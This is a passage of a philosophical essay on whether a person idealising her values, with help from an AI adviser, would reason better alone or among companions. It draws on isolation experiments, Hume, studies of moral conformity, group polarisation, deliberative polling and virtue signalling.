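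Hume thought human minds were generally restless in this way, and that people find it almost impossible to keep their thoughts within the narrow circle of things they talk about and deal with every day. He recommends philosophy as the safest guide beyond that circle, because superstition offers a whole world of new scenes and beings and takes a stronger hold on the mind. He admits that philosophy isn't perfectly safe either, since the Cynics reasoned their way into conduct as extravagant as any monk's. He wishes he could give the founders of philosophical systems a share of the "gross earthy mixture" he finds in honest gentlemen who look after their households, enjoy ordinary recreations and hardly think about philosophy.

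A reflector who lives alone has no such gentlemen around her. But Hume also says that superstition grows easily out of popular opinion, which people usually pick up from one another, so company doesn't guarantee moderation. Boredom could even work against an extreme view, because someone who tires of old ideas will probably tire of the new doctrine too. This helps only if she doesn't hand over her specification while she is still excited about the doctrine.

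We can't tell from the isolation experiments which is more likely. They measured how far people moved towards a message the researchers had chosen, whereas a reflector here is worried about where her opinions would go if nobody were steering them.

A view can be extreme without being distorted. Gloor points out that Jeremy Bentham was already right about many things in the late eighteenth century. Bentham was an early advocate of animal rights and called for the abolition of slavery and equal rights for women, ideas that many of his contemporaries would have thought extreme. If a bored reflector reached similar conclusions and could defend them well, her boredom would not be a good reason to dismiss them. We would have more reason to doubt them if she lost interest in them as soon as she had something else to do.

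### Leaving early

More than a third of the soldiers in the army cubicles asked to come out before the four days were up, although they had all seen the cubicle before they volunteered. Some had become very nervous, and some felt that the silence or darkness was pressing in on them. Those who left early reported more stress than those who stayed, and were more restless and more confused about time. Myers and colleagues found that soldiers tended to become very restless shortly before asking to leave.

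How leaving early affects a reflector's values depends on the rules of the retreat. If she can leave without a result, presumably her existing values stand, and boredom has made her reflection more conservative than she intended. If she must hand over a specification before she can leave, she will hand over whatever she has. She is most likely to do this when she can't bear another day there, which is a bad time to settle her values permanently. An open-minded reflector has more to lose from this than a conservative one, because she was waiting until the end to form her convictions.

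The designers could reduce the danger by letting her leave whenever she likes and asking her to confirm her specification after a month of ordinary life. Hume's despair lifted after an evening with his friends, so a month outside might well dispel some passing moods. It might do less to change opinions she had picked up in isolation, since the word pairs seem to have kept influencing the isolated soldiers after they came out. Hume's evening also made him lose interest in philosophy, at least for a while. A reflector who reviews twenty years of work during a cheerful month among friends might reject good arguments merely because they remind her of a miserable time.

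When people leave solitude early, it also becomes harder to learn what solitude does to people in general. If we compared the values people hold after years alone, we would mostly be studying people who can tolerate that, and they may have cared less about company to begin with.

### From the cubicle to the lake

The army experiment resembles the retreat in that the men volunteered and could leave, but it differs in most other ways. The men lived in darkness and silence with almost nothing to do, whereas the reflector has comfortable rooms, a lake, interesting work and almost unlimited virtual reality. She would therefore probably be less bored than the people in the experiments, but she may well be lonelier, because she might be away from her friends for decades.

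The researchers also took away company, light and sound together, so we can't tell how much of any effect came from the lack of company. The colonel who signed the army report's covering letter remarked that the effects seemed to depend on many conditions besides isolation.

None of these experiments measured considered moral views. Within minutes of hearing the recordings, the students gave their opinions on ghosts, and the soldiers rated Turks, Greeks and Armenians on scales such as good to bad. An opinion about a nation can have moral content, but a quick rating may be much easier to shift than a conclusion that someone has questioned and defended over many years.

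Antarctic winter crews and volunteers on simulated Mars missions spend many months cut off from the rest of the world, but in groups, so their experience is a better guide to reflection with a few fixed companions than to reflection alone.

Hume's riverside walk is closer to the kind of solitude a reflector would choose. He goes because he has had enough of company, and he can go home whenever he wants. His mind feels "all collected within itself", and he turns willingly to subjects he has often found disputed in his reading and conversation. This is only one man's account of a walk, which is very different from a decade alone. But his best thinking in the passage seems to happen between periods of company. The retreat doesn't allow this, because the pause means she has no one to go home to.

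### Removing the capacity for loneliness

A reflector who would be lonely in solitude and swayed by company could ask the AI adviser to remove her capacity for loneliness, and for boredom, before she begins. Gloor asks of any such change whether she should trust the judgement of the person she would become. The answer surely depends on what that person has lost.

Loneliness can teach someone how much a friend mattered, which is hard to learn from a description. The altered reflector might keep her memories of missing people, but they could come to seem like childhood memories of fearing the dark, vivid but no longer a reason to do anything. By Sobel's standard of an accurate picture, the alteration may leave her less well informed, since she can no longer feel what a solitary life would be like for the person she used to be.

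Railton's ideal adviser partly avoids this problem. Lonnie-Plus can know that Lonnie needs clear fluids without being dehydrated himself. Similarly, the altered reflector doesn't have to feel lonely to know that the original woman would be miserable without friends. This works well enough when the question is what would be good for her.

It works less well for her other values. Suppose she has to decide how much the loneliness of strangers matters compared with their freedom. Facts about the original woman's needs can't settle this, because it is one of the questions she entered the retreat to answer. The original woman would have drawn on her own experience of loneliness, whereas the altered woman can consult a record of that experience but may not be moved by it.

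Boredom makes people stop what they are doing, so losing it carries a risk, even though it looks easier to give up because few people would miss it. A reflector caught in Gloor's pleasure simulations would have some chance of leaving if she could still get bored, although sufficiently well-designed pleasures might never bore her. Hume returned to moral philosophy because he had tired of amusement and company, and he might not have returned if he had been unable to tire of them.

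Perhaps the original woman could authorise the change. The retreat already lets her hand authority to a copy of herself if she trusts the experiment, so it would be odd to forbid her from handing it to an altered self. If she understands what the alteration would do and still wants it, the working definition doesn't count its effects as distortions. But she may not be able to understand it well beforehand, because she has never lived without the capacity to feel lonely. Her permission also can't make the altered woman a better judge of friendship.

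A temporary change would be safer. The adviser could dull her loneliness while she works and restore it before she commits to anything. If she then rereads her conclusions and still agrees with them, the change has probably done little harm. If she strongly disagrees with them, she has good reason to trust her restored judgement about friendship, where the experience of loneliness is relevant. It is harder to see what loneliness would add to a question such as how to weigh a small chance of a great benefit, and there she might reasonably keep her earlier conclusion. She would have to decide for herself which questions loneliness is relevant to, and her answer might depend on whether she could feel it at the time. Once it returned, she would also be alone in a mansion after many years without her friends, and would have to make her final decision either lonely or in company.

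## Reasoning alone compared with reasoning in company

Carlsmith imagines a solitary ghost as an adviser, and he would be inclined to listen if it told him not to do something. He trusts it partly because its powers are modest, and it sees the lives of strangers vividly even when they are hazy to him. But the ghost can watch a thousand philosophers at work without any of them being able to tell it that it has misunderstood them. This lack of correction could make it reason worse, even if it never feels lonely.

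In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) instead imagined people developing together. He proposed that a superintelligent AI should carry out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and "had grown up farther together". The AI would act on these idealised wishes where they agreed strongly enough.

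He wants people to grow up together in this procedure because human beings predictably interact, so a model of what someone would decide "alone in a padded cell" would be unrealistic. He also wants to include the social forces that contribute to "niceness". Infants are his extreme case. If the AI worked out the wishes of a six-month-old in isolation, it might produce a kind of super-infant, because nothing in the baby's mind aims at becoming an adult.

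Realism matters for forecasting what people will come to value, but a reflector wants to know what she should value. If company would distort her values, the fact that she would normally have it is no reason to include it. The infants don't settle whether she should reflect in company, because she grew up among other people before entering the retreat.

Choosing social forces because they make people nicer also builds a moral judgement into the procedure. Most of us share that judgement, but someone who thinks niceness is overrated could complain that Yudkowsky has answered part of the question in advance. He calls his procedure a starting point that people's idealised wishes could rewrite, and expects they might leave out some influences, such as the most appealing trash-talk television show. But the people rewriting it would already have grown up farther together, so their approval is open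 to the same doubt as the gratitude of someone who has been brainwashed.

Yudkowsky has a better argument for company, which is that it might correct mistakes people can't see for themselves. He imagines terrorists deciding how to advise an atheist programmer they consider wicked. He thinks they would tell the programmer to distrust his present self and consult a version of himself who had grown up farther together with the rest of humanity, because that version might escape his worst errors. Yudkowsky tries to follow the same advice.

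A later account of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, opens with three conditions: people know what the AI knows, can think as fast as it does and consider every argument, and understand and control themselves better. Growing up together isn't among them, and company appears only in an example where someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family changes his mind after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. He may have needed another person for this, or only the argument, which he could have found by himself.

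### Thinking without new information

In the 1970s the psychologist Abraham Tesser showed that attitudes can become more extreme when people do nothing but think. In one experiment, he and a colleague introduced each participant to a supposed partner who seemed either likeable or unpleasant. Some participants then spent a few minutes thinking about the partner, while others did an unrelated task. Those who had thought about the partner liked the likeable one more and disliked the unpleasant one more than the distracted participants did, although they had learnt nothing new.

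Tesser's explanation was that people think using schemas, or stored assumptions about which features of a thing matter and how they fit together. Someone with a good first impression recalls or infers other points in the partner's favour and plays down whatever doesn't fit. If this is right, people's views should polarise more on subjects where they have a well-developed schema. Tesser and another colleague tested this with football tackles and women's fashions. Thinking polarised men's views more on the tackles and women's more on the fashions, the subjects each group tended to know better at the time.

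A moral theory is a very well-developed schema. Suppose a reflector living alone finds utilitarianism slightly more plausible than its rivals. She thinks about it every day, notices how neatly it handles case after case, and gets used to explaining away the cases it handles badly. After a year she is certain. She may take her certainty as a sign that she has found better reasons, when she has mostly stopped recalling the reasons on the other side. If so, she is mistaken about herself, and the effect is a distortion under the working definition.

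Her certainty could also be well founded. People discover what a theory implies by thinking about it, and a view that becomes more extreme may simply have become more consistent. More time to think doesn't always increase polarisation either. Joshua Clarkson and colleagues reported in 2011 that the effect weakened when people had more time than they could fill with new thoughts, apparently because they became less confident in their existing ones. These experiments lasted minutes and mostly dealt with subjects much less serious than morality, so we can't tell how certain the reflector would be after a year.

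If the reflector had housemates, she could still think about her opinions in private, and a housemate might remind her of a case she had forgotten.

### Criticising one's own reasons and other people's

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think one-sidedness is normal in human reasoning. According to their argumentative theory, published in 2011, people evolved the ability to reason mainly to persuade others and to judge others' attempts to persuade them. Someone who wants to persuade needs reasons for her own side. She can be a little careless about them, since her listeners will object to weak ones. Listeners have to be more careful, or anyone could mislead them. Mercier and Sperber therefore expect people to be lazy and biased when they produce reasons, but fairly demanding when they assess someone else's.

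Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues tested this in 2016. Participants solved reasoning problems and explained their answers. The experimenters later showed them one of their own answers, with their own explanation, as if it were someone else's. Among those who didn't notice, more than half rejected the argument they had given a few minutes earlier, and they were more likely to reject it if the answer was wrong.

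Groups can also solve problems that most of their members would get wrong alone. In a well-known puzzle, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The player has to say which cards they must turn over to check the rule. Most people choose E alone or E and 4, but the right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. In an experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil in 1998, 9% of students working alone got it right, compared with 75% of groups.

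The puzzle has an answer that anyone can recognise once someone explains it. Moral questions are only partly like this, so the case for giving the reflector company is weaker than it looks. Keshmirian, who wrote her doctoral thesis on collective moral judgement, distinguishes intellective tasks, such as solving an equation, from judgemental ones, such as deciding which piece of art is more beautiful. She argues that moral problems have features of both. A housemate can show the reflector that she has a fact wrong or that two of her principles conflict, but he can't show her in the same way which principle to give up.

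Some critics of the argumentative theory doubt its account of evolution, but the reflector only needs to know whether people are better at criticising others' reasons than their own. If they are, she may be able to use this even while living alone. She could write down her arguments, put them away for five years and have the AI adviser mix them with other people's before she reads them again. If she no longer recognised them, she might judge them as strictly as she would a stranger's.

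A person who reflects alone has to think of objections to her views herself. A critic who sees the world differently can raise objections that would never occur to her. Companions who share her opinions might not help much, since they have little reason to look for weaknesses in her arguments. If her companions all disagree with her, she might give way to them before she has heard any good argument.

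### When everyone else gives the same answer

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched another in length, after several actors had confidently given the same wrong answer. *The power of social influence*, a recent replication, reports that Asch's 123 real participants answered wrongly in 36.8% of the trials in which the actors did. The average across 44 later studies that followed his method closely was 25%.

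Kundu and Cummins applied the method to moral dilemmas in 2013. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists their result as a strong conformity effect, but they had only 33 participants, all students. Paruzel-Czachura, Wojciechowska and Bostyn (2023) ran a larger, preregistered study with 120 participants, reported in *Online Moral Conformity*. Some participants answered alone. Each of the others joined a video call with two women and two men who posed as participants but worked for the researchers. The experimenter pretended to draw the speaking order at random, but the real participant always spoke last.

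On eight of the 12 dilemmas, the four confederates all gave the answer that most people had rejected in earlier research. In one, a doctor could save five patients by killing a healthy man for his organs. Nobody who answered alone approved, but 15% did after hearing the confederates approve. In another, a clinic director could stop a woman's life-saving dialysis to spare two other patients serious nausea, and approval rose from 5% to 23%. The confederates could also make people more reluctant to do harm. When they opposed breaking the arm of a terrorist's son to save thousands of people, approval fell from 78% to 62%.

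Answers shifted towards the group's on all eight dilemmas, by an average of about 14 percentage points, though only four of the shifts were statistically significant. The others were mostly a little smaller, so a larger study might have confirmed some of them. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues had expected more conformity than Asch found, because moral questions are harder and more subjective than judging the length of lines. The dilemmas most comparable to Asch's task are those on which almost everyone agreed when alone. The confederates won over fewer than a fifth of participants on these, and most people openly disagreed with four strangers about killing a patient.

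Being physically among other people may affect moral judgement. Lisciandra, Colombo and Nilsenova (2012), in *Conformorality*, found that moral judgements are subject to conformity, especially when other people's presence is strongly felt. They found no such effect when participants only read the others' answers on a screen and typed their own. Participants conformed less about moral norms than about social norms or norms of decency.

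These findings don't show whether anyone's values changed. In the video calls, participants answered aloud in front of the group, and the researchers didn't ask afterwards what they privately thought. *Moral conformity in a digital world* explains that psychologists usually distinguish two reasons for conforming. People may want approval, or they may be unsure and treat the group as a source of information. Conforming to win approval is a form of social signalling, and it might affect only what people say.

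A person reflecting on a moral question can reasonably treat the group as a source of information. If four people approve of something that seems monstrous to her, she might wonder whether she has misunderstood the case. Even if there is no moral truth to find, their agreement may be a sign that she has overlooked a consideration she would care about. It is weaker evidence if the four are her housemates and have lived together for ten years, since three of them may have picked up the opinion from the fourth.

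### Groups that already agree

John Rawls thought that exchanging opinions with others "checks our partiality and widens our perspective". The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2000) quotes this hopeful remark at the start of *Deliberative Trouble?*, an essay on why groups go to extremes. In *Going to Extremes*, Sunstein (2009) says that people who talk an issue over usually move further in the direction they already leaned rather than towards the middle. Psychologists call this group polarisation.

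Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, tested how group discussion changes people's opinions, using 63 citizens of Colorado. They put people from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, into small groups together, and did the same with people from Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. The groups discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, and tried to agree on a position on each. Everyone recorded their opinions anonymously before and after the discussions.

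The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative, so the two cities moved further apart. In the working-paper version, Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie add that opinions within the groups became more alike. Someone in one of these rooms would have seen people reasoning together and reaching agreement, as many of us hope to see in a good discussion.

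Because the opinions were anonymous, the participants weren't just trying to look good to the group. Sunstein's explanation is partly about which arguments people hear. Suppose five of the reflector's six housemates believe that animal suffering matters as much as human suffering. Most of the arguments she hears at dinner will support that view, and some will be new to her. Even though each argument may be sound, together they are a biased sample. People also grow more confident when others agree with them, and confident people tend to take more extreme positions. Concern for their reputation within the group can add to this.

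Under the working definition, the biased sample distorts her values if it moves her only because she thinks she has heard the best arguments on both sides. If she knows that her housemates are one-sided and wants to learn from them anyway, their influence may not count as a distortion. But she may find it hard to correct for the bias, because she would have to guess how good the missing arguments are.

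The Colorado experiment had only 63 participants, all of whom took part in discussions. Some of the shift in their views might therefore have come from thinking about the issues for a while. Tesser's participants became more polarised that way without any discussion. Like-minded company and solitude may have similar effects, since in both cases nobody presents the other side.

### A weekend with people who disagree

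In September 2019, more than 500 registered voters from all over the United States gathered near Dallas for America in One Room, a deliberative poll, which is a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin. The organisers chose the participants at random to roughly mirror the electorate, and sent them a briefing booklet with arguments for and against various policies. Over a long weekend, they discussed immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy in small mixed groups. Trained moderators kept the conversation civil and drew out the quieter people, and the groups could question experts from both sides. No group had to reach a verdict. The participants filled in confidential questionnaires before and after, as did a control group who stayed at home.

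On many of the most divisive proposals, Republicans and Democrats ended up closer together. In the best-known shift, Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40% (Fishkin, cited in Colorado Politics, 2026). Many Republicans had worried that these immigrants paid no taxes and might commit crimes. They learnt in the discussions that undocumented immigrants pay sales and Social Security taxes and have low crime rates. Democrats became less supportive of some expensive programmes their own side had proposed.

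This result is impressive, but we may learn little from it about values. If a man thinks everyone should pay their share, and stops supporting deportation when he learns that immigrants pay taxes, he still holds the same value. His mistake was factual, like Alfred's about the robot puppy. Company helped these Republicans correct their picture of the facts, which is the kind of idealisation Sobel defends. But the reflector in the mansion can already get the facts from her superintelligent adviser. She needs to know how company would then affect her values, which the poll wasn't designed to measure.

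We also can't tell how much of the change came from other people. The control group didn't attend the weekend, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the discussions from that of the experts or the balanced booklet, which someone could also read alone. Meeting people affected by a policy may have made the facts more vivid, as seeing the lives at stake would have done for Denny with his piano, but that is a guess.

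### The group's verdict and its members' opinions

Anita Keshmirian, Ophelia Deroy and Bahador Bahrami compared the moral judgments people make alone with those they agree on in groups. Participants considered dilemmas in which someone broke a moral rule to benefit a larger number of people. They judged the dilemmas privately, then discussed them in groups of four or five and reached a joint verdict, then judged them privately again.

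The joint verdicts were more utilitarian than the private ones, meaning that groups were more willing to accept breaking the rule for the greater good. But according to the highlights in Marginal Revolution's *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2021), the discussion didn't change what the members thought individually, so they had agreed to verdicts they didn't necessarily accept themselves. People were also less stressed in groups. Keshmirian and her colleagues suggest that this explains the difference, because violating a moral norm is less upsetting when people share the decision.

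If they are right, it is hard to say which verdict is less distorted. Distress can stop someone from thinking clearly, as it does for Ernesto under his boulder. It can also be a reaction to something that really is terrible, and calm companions may make a person feel it less strongly than she should. Keshmirian cites other experiments in which groups lied more and were less generous than individuals, so the comfort of a group doesn't always lead to kinder choices.

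A follow-up, *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, casts some doubt on the stress explanation. Someone who approves of killing one person to save five may care a lot about the five, care little about the rule against killing, or simply be more willing to act than to stand by. The researchers used a mathematical model to separate these possibilities. Groups responded more strongly to consequences than individuals did, but cared about moral norms just as much and were no more willing to act. If people in groups found it less upsetting to break a rule, they would presumably give the rule less weight. Perhaps someone in the group usually points out how many lives are at stake, which makes those lives difficult to ignore.

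If the reflector's household agrees on the final specification together, it may contain values that none of them would endorse alone. Keshmirian's results give her a reason to write it by herself, even if she has done all her thinking in company.

### Why some groups polarised and others didn't

The Colorado groups consisted of like-minded people, while those near Dallas were mixed. But the Dallas groups also had moderators and briefing booklets, and didn't have to agree on anything, so we can't conclude that the mixture alone made their results differ.

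Finnish researchers have separated some of these features. In a study published in 2015, Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä assigned people to discuss immigration in either like-minded or mixed groups, and gave all the groups moderators and background information. People who started out hostile to immigration became more tolerant even when they talked only to others who shared their hostility. In an experiment published by Kim Strandberg and colleagues in 2019, everyone discussed a topic with like-minded people. The groups that talked freely polarised, but those with a moderator and rules for discussion did not. Like-minded groups can apparently avoid polarising if someone makes sure that they consider the other side.

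Information probably helps for a similar reason. A booklet with the best arguments for each position supplies what like-minded people would leave out. But whoever writes the booklet has a great deal of power. In a public debate, the writers can ask representatives of each side to check it, but someone reflecting on the whole of ethics would first have to decide what the sides are. Moderation is less of a problem, because a moderator only has to make sure everyone is heard. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* examines whether an AI-assisted moderator could produce some of the effects of a face-to-face deliberative poll.

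Privacy seems to have the narrower effect of freeing people from having to say what the group wants to hear, which may be why the members of Keshmirian's groups returned to their own judgements. But the Colorado participants answered anonymously and still became more extreme, because the discussion had changed what they believed. By voting in secret, the reflector can find out whether she has been going along with her housemates without agreeing, but not whether she agrees with them only because she lives with them.

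She could therefore choose companions who disagree, appoint a moderator, read a balanced set of arguments and record her opinions in private. This would probably protect her from group polarisation, but her company still wouldn't be neutral, because a mixed group has its own average opinion and may pull her towards it. It made sense for the organisers near Dallas to mirror the American electorate, because they wanted to know what it would think. But the reflector wants to know what she herself should value, so it isn't obvious whose opinions her household should mirror.

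Moderate opinions also aren't necessarily better. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000, and suspects that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. If an abolitionist with unusually consistent principles had reflected among a representative sample of her contemporaries, they might have talked her out of some of those principles. She would have needed a fairly conservative strategy to keep the convictions we now admire.

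### From a weekend to twenty years

Most of these studies lasted minutes or hours, and even America in One Room lasted only a weekend. Fishkin and colleagues followed up about a year later and found that the participants differed from the control group in how they intended to vote and how they actually voted. The researchers attribute this mainly to a stronger interest in politics. So a few days of discussion can have lasting effects, but these participants had gone home to their usual friends and newspapers, whereas a reflector would have the same companions every day.

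Short experiments can miss effects that matter over a long period. Suppose that each week in the mansion moves the reflector's opinion on some question 1% of the remaining distance towards her housemates' view, which never changes. An experiment with a hundred participants would probably not detect such a small effect. After a year she would have gone about 41% of the way, and after ten years more than 99%. But if she spent every other week alone, and her opinion drifted back towards her original view at the same rate in those weeks, she would settle roughly halfway between the two.

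We don't know whether real influence adds up like this. The reflector might get used to her housemates and stop noticing their opinions, or one of them might annoy her so much that she moves away from his views. Unlike people in an afternoon's experiment, she would also have time to find flaws in arguments that had impressed her at first. The experiments can identify ways in which company affects reasoning, but effects measured after an hour are a poor guide to how large they would be after twenty years.

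Even the short-term results depend heavily on details. *Rethinking Human Morality in Real-Life Social Contexts* (Vives and Caspar, 2025) cites Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which 65% of participants followed orders to give another person what they believed was a 450-volt shock. In a televised version, 81% obeyed to the end while the presenter stood by, but only 25% did when she left the stage. Vives and Caspar also point out that most studies of moral thinking test people alone, with artificial stories, and often recruit Western students. Findings about how individuals judge dilemmas therefore usually describe people alone in a laboratory or at a computer, which is also an unusual setting.

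A reflector could run a longer test on herself by recording her views before she meets her companions, after some years with them, and again after a long period away. If a new conviction survived the time alone, she would have some reason to think it didn't depend on their presence. But she might find, like Hume, that her opinions changed every time she moved between solitude and company. In that case, she couldn't use the test to decide which opinions to hand over.

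## Social signalling and what happens when it is removed

When a participant on a video call agreed with four strangers that a doctor should kill a healthy man for his organs, she may have trusted their judgement, or she may just have wanted to seem agreeable, which would be signalling even if she didn't realise it.

A reflector could live alone to avoid this influence, but might keep signalling even when nobody is there to notice. Some writers also think that people reason worse without an audience or rivals.

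### Lying, conformity and grandstanding

Signalling differs from lying in that the speaker may believe everything she says. A woman who tells her housemates that she gives a tenth of her income to charity may be telling the truth, and she may be mentioning it because it makes her look generous. Tosi and Warmke (2020) point out in *Moralising to Impress* that people who use moral talk to impress others can still speak the truth.

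Signalling also differs from conformity because it can move a person away from the group's opinion. For example, a philosopher might defend a shocking conclusion at dinner because it makes her look fearless. Someone reflecting on moral questions would miss this influence if she checked only whether she was drifting towards her housemates' views.

Moral grandstanding is a narrower idea, which Warmke and Tosi (2016) define in *Moral Grandstanding* as the use of public discourse for moral self-promotion. A grandstander contributes to a public moral discussion partly because she wants others to be impressed by her moral qualities. In the magazine *The Philosopher*, they add that this is often only one of her motives. She may talk about poverty both to seem caring and to make more people aware of it.

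Signalling doesn't require a public discussion, or even a wish to impress. Someone who has absorbed the moral tastes of her circle may show that she belongs to it without thinking about her reputation. The wish for recognition can also be modest. A reviewer of Tosi and Warmke's *Grandstanding* objects in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that people who want their peers to see them as morally respectable don't necessarily want to seem superior, and that there are legitimate reasons to value their respect. In a shared mansion, most signalling would probably be of this modest kind, since housemates who expect to spend twenty years together would each like the others to think them decent.

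### How a display becomes a conviction

Signalling can change what a reflector values as well as what she says. A view that she adopts for show at dinner may become sincere, as Betty's passion for her cause did, and she may then include it when she writes down her values in private.

The process could begin with a reward. Suppose the reflector remarks one evening that nobody should own more than they need. She hasn't thought about it much, but her housemates are impressed, so she says it again the next day, more firmly. Tosi and Warmke note that the desire to stand out can push people towards more extreme stances. If one of her housemates already says this, she may have to say that luxury is theft to get the same reaction.

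Then someone asks about her expensive watch. By now the others know her as the person with strict views on property, and she will look insincere if she backs down, so she gives the watch away. Tosi and Warmke (2021), in *Moral Grandstanding as a Threat to Free Expression*, argue that grandstanding makes it harder to change one's mind and makes people less likely to challenge popular views. A housemate who doubted her position may therefore have kept quiet.

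After that she often has to explain why she did it. She collects arguments for her view, and since people tend to be lazy critics of their own reasons, she doesn't look hard for objections. A year later she has a long list of arguments and has forgotten the dinner where it started. She is now completely sincere, and will write the view into her specification even if nobody else ever reads it.

Psychologists have tested part of this process by asking people to argue for a position they reject. In 2024, David Vaidis and colleagues published a test with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. People who wrote an essay against their own opinion ended up closer to the essay's position than people who wrote about something neutral. According to the usual explanation, people want their attitudes to match what they have freely done, so they should change their minds more if they felt free to refuse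 the task. Vaidis and colleagues found no significant difference. Arguing for a view seems to make people more favourable to it, but the wish to be consistent may not be the reason. They may instead persuade themselves with the arguments they think up.

That would make the reflector's new conviction harder to dismiss, because reasons persuaded her, even if they were a one-sided selection. Under the working definition, her conviction is a distortion if she holds it only because she wrongly thinks the arguments originally won her over. It is also a distortion if her starting self would have refused to let admiration shape her values. Many people would refuse, but some deliberately choose friends they look up to, hoping that wanting those friends' respect will make them better people.

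### What observers reward

In 2016, Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett reported experiments on whether people benefit socially from refusing to sacrifice one person to save many. More than 2,400 participants learnt how somebody else had responded to a dilemma, such as whether to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others. They rated people who refused to push him as more moral and trustworthy. They also entrusted more money to those people in games and were more confident of getting it back.

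Participants also placed more trust in someone who accepted the sacrifice if she had found the decision difficult than if she had found it easy. When the person at risk had said that he was willing to die, or that he wanted to live, participants preferred whoever respected his wishes, even if this meant killing him.

A reflector who would like her housemates to trust her therefore has a motive to reject such sacrifices, or at least to look anguished when she accepts one. But she also has a motive to accept other utilitarian views. In a 2021 study of nearly 24,000 people in 22 countries, Everett and many colleagues found that participants trusted leaders less if those leaders endorsed sacrificing some people to save others, but more if they endorsed helping everyone equally, regardless of nationality. Utilitarians usually recommend both. A reflector who wanted to look trustworthy would accept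 one half of the theory and reject the other, so giving more or less weight to all her utilitarian judgements wouldn't correct for the influence of company.

These experiments measured what observers reward, but they didn't test whether people adjust their judgements to earn the reward. Sarah Rom and Paul Conway tested this in seven studies published in 2018. People correctly predicted that refusing to cause harm for the greater good would make them seem warmer, and that accepting such harm would make them seem more competent. In three of the studies, the researchers varied which of these traits the situation favoured. People shifted their public answers towards the favoured trait, but not their private ones.

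This is fairly reassuring for a reflector who writes her specification alone. Her answers at dinner may depend on whether her housemates admire kindness or cleverness, while her private opinion stays the same. But people in a short experiment don't have to defend their public answers for a year, or give away a watch because of them. Rom and Conway's results suggest that signalling affects speech first. They don't show how long a person can keep saying something without coming to believe it.

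### Virtue as a contest

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI, has a much gloomier view of how people come by their values. He thinks that most people's morality comes from contests for status, in which they gain standing by displaying virtue. In a 2021 essay, he worries that many AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people want, assume that people suspect they are confused about morality and want to reason their way out. He thinks this describes only a small minority, notably moral philosophers and the researchers themselves, and quotes Carlsmith, who trusts his ghost, as an example.

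He takes this account from Will Storr's book *The Status Game*. Storr says that moral displays are useful because the promise of status nudges people into putting others first. His evidence includes a study of 11,672 organ donations in the United States, of which only 31 were anonymous. This is weak evidence, since many living donors give a kidney to a relative or friend, who would almost certainly know about it. A better example is the writer Arthur Koestler, who joined the Communist Party in 1931. Koestler described a state of rapture in which the whole universe fell into a pattern and every question had an answer. Storr argues that the party offered Koestler a new way to gain status, but Koestler didn't experience it that way.

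Wei Dai fears that if AI systems learnt to serve people faithfully, they might help people act on values that came out of such contests. One critic replied that nearly everyone's morality depends on status, and that moral philosophers just belong to a group that awards it differently. Wei Dai agreed, and said he had made the same point himself. If they are right, a reflector may have acquired her enthusiasm for careful reflection the same way others acquire a political cause. Going to the mansion may not take her out of the contest, since people in her circle may admire her for going.

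The same critic disagreed with him about what the contests do, arguing that people's values are largely genetic and hardly change, and that the contests determine only which values people pretend to have. A reflector would then need only privacy to stop pretending. The private answers in Rom and Conway's studies fit this view quite well, but Koestler's conversion fits it badly unless he already held communist values beforehand.

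### In defence of signalling

The philosopher Neil Levy thinks that virtue signalling deserves a better reputation. He says that people who accuse someone of it are charging her with a kind of hypocrisy, because she claims to care about an issue but mainly cares about how she looks. Levy replies that signals help people cooperate. Strangers need to know whom they can rely on, but anyone can claim to be reliable. A signal that takes sacrifice is more informative because fewer people would bother to fake it. For example, someone who fasts for a month every year gives others in her religion a good reason to believe she shares their commitments.

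Levy also argued in a 2020 paper that signals provide evidence about morality itself. If many people confidently condemn something, a listener learns that the view is widely and firmly held, and she can reasonably take this into account.

Both arguments defend signalling as a social practice better than they defend it as an influence on idealised values. The reflector needs to get on with her housemates, but the rest of the world is on pause, so she has few other people to cooperate with. A view that helps her cooperate also isn't necessarily one she would hold if she understood it better. The argument from evidence depends on why her housemates are speaking. If five of them condemn eating meat only to impress the sixth, she learns very little from their agreement.

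In *What's Wrong With Virtue Signaling?*, Fanciullo and Hill make a related reply to Levy and to Evan Westra, another defender of virtue signalling. Fanciullo and Hill argue that virtue signalling supports public moral discourse only to the extent that it is an instance of something more general, which they call norm signalling. If so, the reflector might get the benefits without the contest for status. For instance, her housemates could tell her in unsigned notes which norms they accept, and nobody would earn admiration for it.

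Levy limits his defence to moral virtues. In *Intellectual Virtue Signaling*, Levy (2023) argues that people who advertise their supposed intellectual virtues are far more likely to do harm, because they distract attention from genuine expertise and give contrarian opinions undue prominence. He suggests being suspicious of people who quickly offer opinions on one fashionable topic after another without relevant expertise. This is a problem for a mansion full of philosophers, who may care more about seeming clever than about seeming kind. A philosopher there could get more attention by arguing that cruelty is sometimes obligatory than by saying it is wrong, and after defending this for a few years she might believe it.

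### Signalling with nobody watching

Living alone may not free a reflector from concern for reputation, since Jillian Jordan and David Rand have found signs that this concern continues when people are anonymous. In experiments they published in 2020, participants learnt that a stranger had behaved selfishly, and could report their outrage or pay to punish the stranger. Only some participants also had a chance to share money with someone else.

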